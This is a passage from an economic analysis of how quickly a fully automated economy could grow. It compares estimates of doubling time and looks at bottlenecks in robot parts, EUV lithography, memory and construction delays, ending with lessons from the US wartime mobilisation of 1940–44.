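Davidson and Hadshar prefer to estimate the doubling time by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that pace, they would need about two years to produce as much value as their own capital. Building factories quickly costs extra, and robots would add to the cost, but the factories could also run at night. They think running at night would at least roughly offset the extra costs, and that AI management could make the factories two to four times as productive. This gives a doubling time of a year or less.

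The calculation leaves out compounding. If manufacturers reinvested their output as it appeared, their capital would grow at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 per year and double in about 17 months, even before any gain from AI. The calculation also leaves out much of the supply chain, because value added excludes the electricity, ore and transport that manufacturers buy, and the $5.4 trillion excludes the power stations, mines and railways that provide them. In addition, a food factory's output could not become new equipment. Binder's model includes all the supplying sectors and still gives a doubling time of 1.2 years at current plant use, so these limitations may matter less than they seem to.

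The second method starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a little for the factory, because the maker spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would have to recover the cost of new factories within a year, which would make this part of the price ten times as large. A five-month doubling would also require building factories in a few weeks, which no one could do. With these corrections, the doubling time becomes one to two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might then halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the doubling time back to about one year.

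Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second estimate, which they give as about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make as producers gained experience. In the industries that Davidson and Hadshar list, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times, except for computer chips, whose costs fall much faster. For the US economy as a whole, it takes three doublings. They expect robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate rises steadily, doubling with every three doublings of robots, the tenth doubling takes six and a half weeks, and all ten take about four years and four months.

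For this to happen, almost everything has to get cheaper, not just robots. In Binder's model, robots and computing together add only about a month to the fifteen months the economy would need to reproduce itself, so even free robots would hardly speed up growth. Davidson and Hadshar mention this problem as a major uncertainty. It matters most for their long-run projection, in which the number of humanoids grows a billionfold, or thirty doublings, and the doubling time falls to a few hours. The power supply could not double thirty times. Their robots would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is only about nine doublings above present energy use. If the cost of power halves with every three doublings, it would fall to about an eighth, rather than the thousandth that thirty doublings would bring. If the rest of industry learned at the same pace as the power sector, the doubling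 time would fall only to about six weeks.

### Parts for humanoid robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine factories and parts to estimate how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, that people still run the factories, and that robots don't yet help to build robots.

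| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production | Clearly achievable rate by end of 2030 | Plausible if expansion goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to the future, because companies make so few of them and sell most for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles only about every eight years. Denain and Rivière used past emergencies to estimate how much a surge in demand could change this. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, a shock multiplied the yearly growth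 factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying those multipliers to drones, arms and wheeled robots gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints that turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into slow, strong movement. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of them a year. If robot makers bought them all, they could build 500,000 humanoids a year, and the supply of a second type of reducer sets the same limit. Torque sensors and position encoders would run out at 1.25 million robots, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are so plentiful that building a million robots a year would barely affect their markets.

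Robots with skilful hands would need many more parts. Tesla's latest design has about 50 motorised joints in each hand. If other makers followed, each robot could need three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would slow the first wave, because warehouse and light factory work doesn't need such hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

They expect a demand shock to raise the output of reducers 10- to 30-fold. Over three years, that means doubling every 7 to 11 months, fast enough for an economy that doubles once a year. Reducers must be made to within thousandths of a millimetre, but they don't require the dust-free rooms of a chip plant, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. So output of the scarcest part could grow at the necessary pace, even though it limits production to a low level today.

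Dependence on China is a more serious weakness. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* reports that motorised joints, which contain rare-earth magnets refined mostly in China, account for 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. According to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the US as in China. If that extra cost applied to every robot, the doubling time in Binder's model would rise by only about two weeks, but a sudden loss of Chinese magnets or gearboxes could stop production, as the export controls of 2025 did in some car factories.

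### The dispute over advanced chips

The reader who expected chipmaking to become the bottleneck doubted that more spending could quickly expand such a complex industry. But Binder thinks chips are too small a part of the economy's capital to hold the economy back.

Binder is right about cost. Chips account for about half the value of a data centre in his model. If they became ten times as expensive, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.68, judging from the effect of data centres as a whole. Long lead times act like a higher cost, as they do for nuclear reactors. In an economy growing at 0.7 per year, a three-year wait makes equipment in effect eight times as expensive. Equipment is only part of a chip's cost, so the effect on growth would be smaller than that of a tenfold rise in chip costs.

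An advanced chip plant now costs more than $10 billion, and the price has doubled about every four years, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, typically invests 30–50% of its revenue. Suppose a chipmaker invests 40%, grows by 15% a year and loses 20% of the value of its equipment each year. Its equipment is then worth about 1.1 years of revenue. To double every year, the company would have to invest slightly more than its entire revenue. Outside investors could pay for that if chips were scarce enough, and the sums would be small for an economy that put most of its output into new capital.

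As with minerals, however, a small cost share is reassuring only if higher spending brings more supply. That depends on whether each step of chipmaking can expand, and how quickly.

### From printing machines to finished chips

Advanced chips start with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by someone who works in the industry, puts ASML's capacity at about 65 EUV machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Dylan Patel, the analyst who founded SemiAnalysis, estimates that ASML makes about 70 a year now and will make about 100 by 2030, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks' notes on an interview with him.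 That growth is less than 10% a year, far below what an economy doubling every year would need.

The existing machines could make a large number of AI chips, though. Patel estimates that it takes 3.5 EUV machines to supply one gigawatt of AI chips, and that about 700 will exist by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts. This is presumably their annual output, since the machines work for many years. At Binder's 12 kilowatts per server, 200 gigawatts would power nearly 17 million servers. If each replaces 130 workers, they could do the work of about 2.2 billion people, well over half of the world's workforce.

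If chips last five years, the same machines could keep 1,000 gigawatts of data centres supplied, enough to do the work of about 11 billion people, or three times the present workforce. An automated economy as large as today's could therefore double once or twice before it needed more lithography. The estimate is generous because it leaves no machines for making phone or car chips. It also depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. If it took ten times as much, the machines could support the equivalent of only 1.1 billion people, and chips would run short before AI had replaced a third of today's workforce.

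The essay on chip manufacturing argues that ASML could not easily expand faster, even with AI engineers who worked 100 to 1,000 times faster than people, because it depends on specialised suppliers with limits of their own. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes the mirrors, which have to be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. The argument is strong for the first years of advanced AI, but it explicitly assumes no humanoid robots. Once robots could do the physical work, ASML's suppliers could expand without training thousands of technicians. They would still have to reproduce skills that a few firms have refined over decades, and no one has shown how long that would take with abundant AI engineering.

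ASML's present plans reflect what customers are prepared to order, so they don't settle the matter. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that chipmakers must commit tens of billions of dollars to a plant years before they can be sure of demand. This makes them cautious, but they do respond when demand holds up. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, a market newsletter, reported in August 2026 that ASML planned to expand its capacity and that TSMC had raised its investment.

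After lithography and hundreds of other steps, packaging joins the processor to its memory. This was the scarcest step in 2023, according to the notes on Patel's interview. Power and data centres then became the main constraint in 2024 and 2025, followed by advanced chips and memory in 2026. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has likewise said that customers consider his company's chips the bottleneck, not power. Patel expects EUV machines to become the main constraint between 2028 and 2030. The industry expanded packaging quickly once it was scarce, which is encouraging, but EUV machine production would be much harder to expand because the machines are more complex and only one company makes them.

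The history of the chip industry shows how weak the feedback is when only computing improves. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* observes that chipmakers have used better chips to make better chips for decades, and have grown faster than the world economy, but not explosively. Throughout that time they needed human engineers and technicians, chips were only a small part of the equipment in their plants, and faster computers could not build a clean room. This history is sometimes offered as evidence against explosive growth, but an industry that machines could reproduce in full would be a different case.

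### Older chips

Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand but production of older kinds of chip would not be. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, which summarises Patel's interview, mentions that machines using deep ultraviolet light, an older technology, can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation by printing fine patterns in several passes. Companies other than ASML also make these machines.

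Two of Nvidia's AI chips give an idea of the penalty for doing without EUV. The A100 of 2020 is a 7-nanometre chip that TSMC makes without EUV, while the H100, the chip in Binder's server, requires it. On the same type of calculation, an H100 is about 3.2 times as fast and draws 1.75 times as much power. Doing the same work with A100s would therefore take about 3.2 times as many chips and 1.8 times as much electricity.

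Using older chips would slow an automated economy only slightly at the central estimate of computing per worker. Even if every A100 cost as much as an H100, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.73. The electricity for one worker's share of a server would rise from about 90 watts to 165. At ten times the central estimate, computing alone would use about 1.7 kilowatts per worker, not far below the world's present energy use per person, and the economy would take about two years to double. A failure to expand EUV lithography would therefore slow an automated economy but not stop it, unless computing needs were near the top of the plausible range.

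Making chips in several passes also takes more machines per wafer, so the older technology would need a large expansion of its own. And older processors still need memory.

### The memory shortage of 2026

An AI processor spends much of its time fetching data, and it sits idle unless it has large amounts of fast memory, or DRAM, close by. The memory in AI servers takes up more of a wafer than ordinary memory of the same capacity, so when AI companies bought more of it, memory makers had less room on their production lines to make memory for phones and computers.

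According to notes by 2ooks, memory now takes about 30% of the capital spending of the largest technology companies, and DRAM prices are heading for roughly four to five times their earlier level. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* finds the same pattern across the chip market, where rising prices are now the main source of growth. Without price rises, the market is growing by only 11% a year, and sales of electronic products are growing slowly. TechInsights attributes the price-led growth to both the shortage and lasting changes in the industry, such as slower improvement in chips and the rise of very large data centre companies.

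Some buyers protected themselves by ordering early. According to Web Directions, Nvidia secured most of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors and most of its high-bandwidth memory, leaving less for competitors such as Google and Amazon. Early orders determine who gets the memory, but they increase the supply only if they lead makers to build plants.

The shortage is consistent with memory being a complement with a low σ over a year or two. Buyers could not do without memory, so they paid several times as much and spent a larger share of their budgets on it. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought memory was a good indicator of what a sudden acceleration of the economy would look like, which seems right for the early stage. AI companies have kept building data centres, but at a higher cost, and makers of other products have had to compete with them for memory.

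The memory shortage is much weaker evidence about how fast production could grow if memory makers expected demand to double every year. TechInsights notes that sales of chipmaking equipment had been growing slowly, so the industry was not expanding at full speed when the shortage began. Patel says a chip plant takes two years or more to build, so a plant begun in early 2026 cannot produce memory before 2028, whatever the price. With a two-year delay, a memory maker preparing for yearly doublings would have to start building new plants with four times its present capacity within the next twelve months, long before customers needed any of it.

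## Today's mix of industries and the time it takes to build

An automated economy could not grow at its maximum rate at first, because today's industries make too little machinery and metal. Factories would first have to make the machines that make more machines, and each round of building takes time. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

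### Machines before power plants

The imaginary economy that makes only machines and energy shows why the first doubling is slow. Each machine in a factory makes two new ones a year. The economy grows fastest, at 1.11 per year, when 56% of its machines are in factories and the rest are in power plants. Suppose it starts instead with 10 machines in factories and 90 in power plants. It then has more energy than it can use, but it makes only 20 new machines a year.

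The owners can double energy output in 1.8 years if they keep all the new machines in the factories at first. Sending every new machine to the power plants instead would take four and a half years. The number of machines in the factories doubles about every four months and passes 110 after 1.2 years, when the mix is right. Both sectors then grow together, and energy output doubles seven and a half months later. The next doubling takes another seven and a half months.

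For the first 1.2 years of this plan, energy output doesn't grow, while machine output grows elevenfold. The shortage during this period is in machines, so anyone who measured the economy by its energy supply would wrongly conclude that energy was holding it back.

Economists know the general version as the turnpike theorem. A driver on a long journey saves time by going to the motorway first, even if it lies in the wrong direction, and leaving it only near the destination. The motorway stands for the mix of sectors that grows fastest. Paul Samuelson conjectured the result in 1949, and McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, proved that efficient paths converge to this mix in a broad class of input-output models. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved a stronger version, in which efficient paths spend most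 of the planning period using only the processes that are profitable at von Neumann's prices. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, examined how much of the theory still holds if production methods change over time, as they surely would in an economy with many AI engineers.

Near the end of the plan, the best investments depend on the goal again. If the owners of the two-product economy wanted only one doubling of energy, they could reach it almost three months sooner by sending all new machines to the power plants after the first 1.1 years. For a goal many doublings away, such a switch makes little difference, so a planner can work out the early investments without knowing what people will eventually want.

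The theorem describes the best path, which markets may not find. *Application of a turnpike theorem to planning for efficient accumulation* (Tsukui, 1968), an early application to planning, used Japan as an example. The theorem also doesn't specify how many years it takes to reach the right mix. That depends on the starting point, which the input-output tables show for the United States.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

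Binder starts with a simple calculation. Investors put a fraction s of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and so grows at its maximum rate, g. If GDP is Y, the sector's capital after t years is

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output requires κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY, so the first doubling takes

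t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s) years.

About 13% of US GDP now goes into buildings and equipment. Binder calculates that if all of that went to the automated sector, output would double in about five years. With 0.1% of GDP, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output. A few determined investors could therefore start the process without the rest of the economy.

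The formula assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the new sector needs to buy, which is unlikely for machine tools. Binder therefore built a second model, with 71 sectors, that starts from the actual US mix of industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more. No sector can produce more than its installed capacity. People keep consuming exactly what they consume today, and foreign trade doesn't change.

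Machinery and primary metals double within months in this model, because the economy makes so little of them now and every growing sector needs more of them. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the sectors that matter for growth, because they are already a large part of the economy, most of their output is in use, and each unit of extra output requires a lot of equipment. Binder uses utilities to measure the whole economy, since everything needs energy.

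| How plants run | Utilities reach twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The third doubling takes 1.5 years in the first row and 1.1 in the second. At the 71-sector model's maximum growth rates, a doubling takes 1.3 and 1.0 years respectively, so by then the economy has nearly reached the mix of industries that grows fastest. Running plants at night helps so much because it raises the output of machinery at once, before anyone builds a new factory. Making robots and computing free would help far less, bringing the first doubling forward by only about ten weeks with plants running as now.

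These figures assume that new equipment works as soon as somebody pays for it, and that the economy reinvests all the growth in its output. The second assumption is extreme, because consumption would stay at today's level while saving rose to more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. The next table allows for construction delays and lower saving, with plants running around the clock.

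| Largest share of output that goes into investment | First doubling, no delay | First doubling, half-year delay | First doubling, one-year delay | Second doubling complete, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.5 years |

Raising the limit from 50% to 100% brings the first doubling forward by only about two months. The planner could save more money but couldn't buy more machinery, because the sectors that make it are still too small. A half-year delay has a much larger effect, putting off the first doubling by 1.7 years, because it affects each round of building in turn, first the machines that make machines, then the turbines and solar panels, then the power plants.

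Binder let the planner dismantle any existing buildings and equipment in the United States and reuse the parts. This saved a few months at most, even when nothing was lost in the conversion. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it, such as shops and offices, is of no use to a fast-growing industry. People still need most of these assets, and a house contains little that a steel mill could use.

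Four to five years is a reasonable central estimate for the first doubling if the model's assumptions hold. Some of them are optimistic. The model starts with a mature automated economy, in which investors know what to build and robots know how to build it. Early construction would probably be slower. Binder also expects a scramble for machinery and building workers that raises the prices of physical goods at first, and companies facing those prices can't foresee the future as the planner in his model does. But firms would probably have expanded their machinery and chip plants considerably before AI could do all work, which would shorten the transition. Binder left both effects out because he had no good way to estimate them.

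The model uses 71 sectors because the 398-sector tables were too large for this calculation. It therefore has one figure for utilities and cannot show a shortage of transformers or turbines within that sector. Shortages of a few such products could make growth in the first years slower than the table suggests, even if they hardly affected the growth rate later.

### What a delay does to compounding growth

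The earlier calculation for plants that take two years to build works for any delay. If each plant produces enough in a year to build k more, and a plant starts working L years after the owners commit the materials, the growth rate has to satisfy

g = k × e^(−gL).

The table shows the solutions.

| Delay L (years) | Growth rate if k = 1 | If k = 2 | If k = 10 | Plants under construction per 100 working plants, if k = 1 |
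|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 76 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 135 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 277 |

When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, it slows growth only slightly, to a rate of roughly k(1 − kL). An economy that would grow by 3% a year without delays still grows by 2.8% if everything takes two years to build, which helps explain why growth forecasters today rarely worry about construction times.

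At high growth rates, better equipment helps much less than shorter delays. Plants that are ten times as productive make the economy grow ten times as fast if there is no delay, but with a five-year delay they only about double the growth rate, from 0.27 to 0.57. Taking logarithms of the equation shows that a 1% rise in k raises the growth rate by 1/(1 + gL) per cent, while a 1% cut in the delay raises it by gL/(1 + gL) per cent. Cutting the delay therefore raises growth more than increasing k by the same percentage when gL is above 1. For k = 1, this means a delay of more than 2.7 years.

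The last column of the table shows why starting more projects at once makes up for only part of the delay. Builders in this economy constantly start new projects, and with a two-year delay, more plants are under construction than in operation. But the steel for each new project has to come from plants that are already operating, since half-built plants contain a great deal of steel but produce none. If builders tried to start twice as many projects, they would run out of materials.

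Construction projects use their materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build and the materials arrive steadily, they wait about three months on average before the factory is finished, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the effective delay as half the construction time. It also applies different delays to structures and equipment. With a two-year delay for structures and none for equipment, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 per year. The one-sector equation would give 0.37 because it applies the two-year delay to all of the economy's capital, though structures are only about half of it.

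Investors already pay interest while they wait for a plant to be built, but at 5% a year, a two-year wait adds only about 10% to its cost. Slower construction methods that save money therefore make sense now, although they would be a serious mistake in an economy that doubled every year.

### Permits, queues and physical work

Most of today's lead times include a lot of waiting, so it is hard to tell from them how long the delays would be in an automated economy. CURT (2025), an American construction trade body, reports that key electrical equipment for data centres can take 18 to 36 months to procure. The table gives rough figures for several kinds of project.

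| Project | Usual time today | What takes most of it | Physical work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mine | Often more than 15 years from discovery | Exploration, studies, finance and permits | 2–3 years |
| Nuclear reactor in Europe or the US | 10 years or more | Licensing, design changes and repeated work | About 4 years in the fastest Japanese cases |
| Advanced chip plant in the US | 3–4 years | Construction, then installing and adjusting the machines | About 2 years |
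| Large solar farm in the US | About 5 years from the request for a grid connection | Grid studies and permits | Less than a year |
| Large power transformer | 2–3 years | The maker's backlog | About 3 months |
| Large factory | 1–2 years | Construction | Less than 6 months in the fastest cases |

The queues would disappear if the economy had the right mix of industries. They matter during the transition, but the 71-sector model already includes part of their effect, because no sector can sell more than its capacity allows. Adding today's waiting times to the model as construction delays would count the same shortage twice.

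How long permits take depends on what governments want. In 2022, when Germany was short of gas, it passed a special law that shortened the procedures for terminals that import liquefied gas, and the first one opened at Wilhelmshaven less than 200 days after work began. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives another fast example, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which was built in 168 days. These projects show that building this fast is possible, but they had strong political support and used familiar technology, so they don't show how long other projects are likely to take. If every new mine had to go through today's procedures, the first extra copper would arrive long after utilities reach eight times their present output in Binder's model.

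AI could shorten much of what remains. It could speed up the engineering and, as *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* suggests, quickly train more technicians to repair the machines in chip plants. Engineers could also design a mine and its processing plant while drilling continued, and robots could build large sections of both off site. Many construction delays occur because one crew has to wait for another or redo its own work, and better planning would prevent some of them.

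Chemistry also limits how fast things can be built. Precast concrete takes about two weeks to cure. A wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to make because it goes through hundreds of steps in order, and a new plant needs many such rounds before most of its chips work. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in February 2024, less than two years after construction began, but mass production did not start until the end of that year. AI engineers could learn more from each round, but they would still have to wait for the wafers. In his later calculations, Binder assumes that most production cycles could shrink by two thirds, but those of farming and forestry by only a fifth.

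None of these physical delays is long enough to stop an economy from doubling every year or two, but they do affect which sector falls behind. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, software improvements have the shortest delays (training a new AI system takes about three months), and chip production probably has the longest. AI could therefore improve several times before the first new chip plants are finished.

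Until new capacity opens, an input the economy can reproduce behaves like a fixed factor, and the low short-run elasticities apply. A shortage can then do real damage even in a sector that would never limit growth in the long run. Builders can avoid much of this damage by ordering early, provided they believe the demand will come.

### American mobilisation, 1940–44

The American war economy is the best historical test of such a rapid change in the mix of industries. Yearly aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. Car makers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. The government paid for most of the new factories, so companies did not have to worry about demand after the war.

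Machine tools ran short first, because every arms factory needed lathes and milling machines before it could make anything. Sales of machine tools rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, then fell a year before arms production peaked. This is roughly the optimal path under the turnpike theorem for a goal a few years away, which is to build the machines first and switch to the final product as the deadline approaches.

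Growth was also uneven in the way Binder's model predicts. Aluminium production more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943, from a small base. Steel output, already huge, grew by only about a third by 1944. Electric utilities generated about 60% more in 1944 than in 1940. Machinery grew quickly and electricity slowly, although electricity did not hold back arms production much.

The harder problem was dividing up the metal. At first the government gave urgent contracts a priority rating, which moved them to the front of the queue. But officials gave out more top ratings than the supply of steel, copper and aluminium could meet, and half-finished projects tied up materials while they waited for missing parts. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan calculated that the military's plans for the following year exceeded what the economy could produce, and after a bitter argument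 the military cut them by more than a tenth. Some of the cuts fell on new factories, which would have used steel immediately and produced weapons too late.

The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942 and fully in force by July 1943, replaced the ratings with quantities of metal. The army, the navy and other agencies stated how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed. Each quarter, the War Production Board divided the expected supply among the agencies, which passed their shares on to contractors and, through them, to suppliers. Controlling these three metals was enough to control most arms production, because almost every weapon needed at least one of them and nobody could expand the supply within a quarter.

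Producers also replaced scarce materials faster than peacetime experience would suggest. The Mint made the 1943 penny out of steel to save copper, and ammunition makers used steel instead of brass for some cartridge cases. The Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind the magnets of a uranium plant in Tennessee, since silver conducts electricity even better than copper. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, but producers had lacked a reason to build the plants until Japan captured the plantations that supplied most natural rubber. American production of synthetic rubber rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944.

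After the war, according to Binder, military planners took up Leontief's input-output tables to study how fast industry could mobilise again.

The war is an imperfect test because some conditions raised growth and others held it back. Total US output rose by about three-quarters in four years, which is less than one doubling. Some of that growth came from using what already existed, since the country entered the war with about one worker in seven unemployed and many factories partly idle. But people still did the work, millions of them left for the armed forces, and the output went into weapons instead of more factories. An automated economy would not have a shortage of workers or need to stop investing.

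In Binder's model, machinery output doubles within months. Sales of American machine tools grew more slowly between 1939 and 1942, doubling about every 13 months despite almost unlimited demand and government money. Robots might explain the difference, since skilled machinists were scarce in 1941 and took years to train. If robots don't explain it, and machinery takes a year or more to double at the start, electricity's first doubling would take longer than four or five years.
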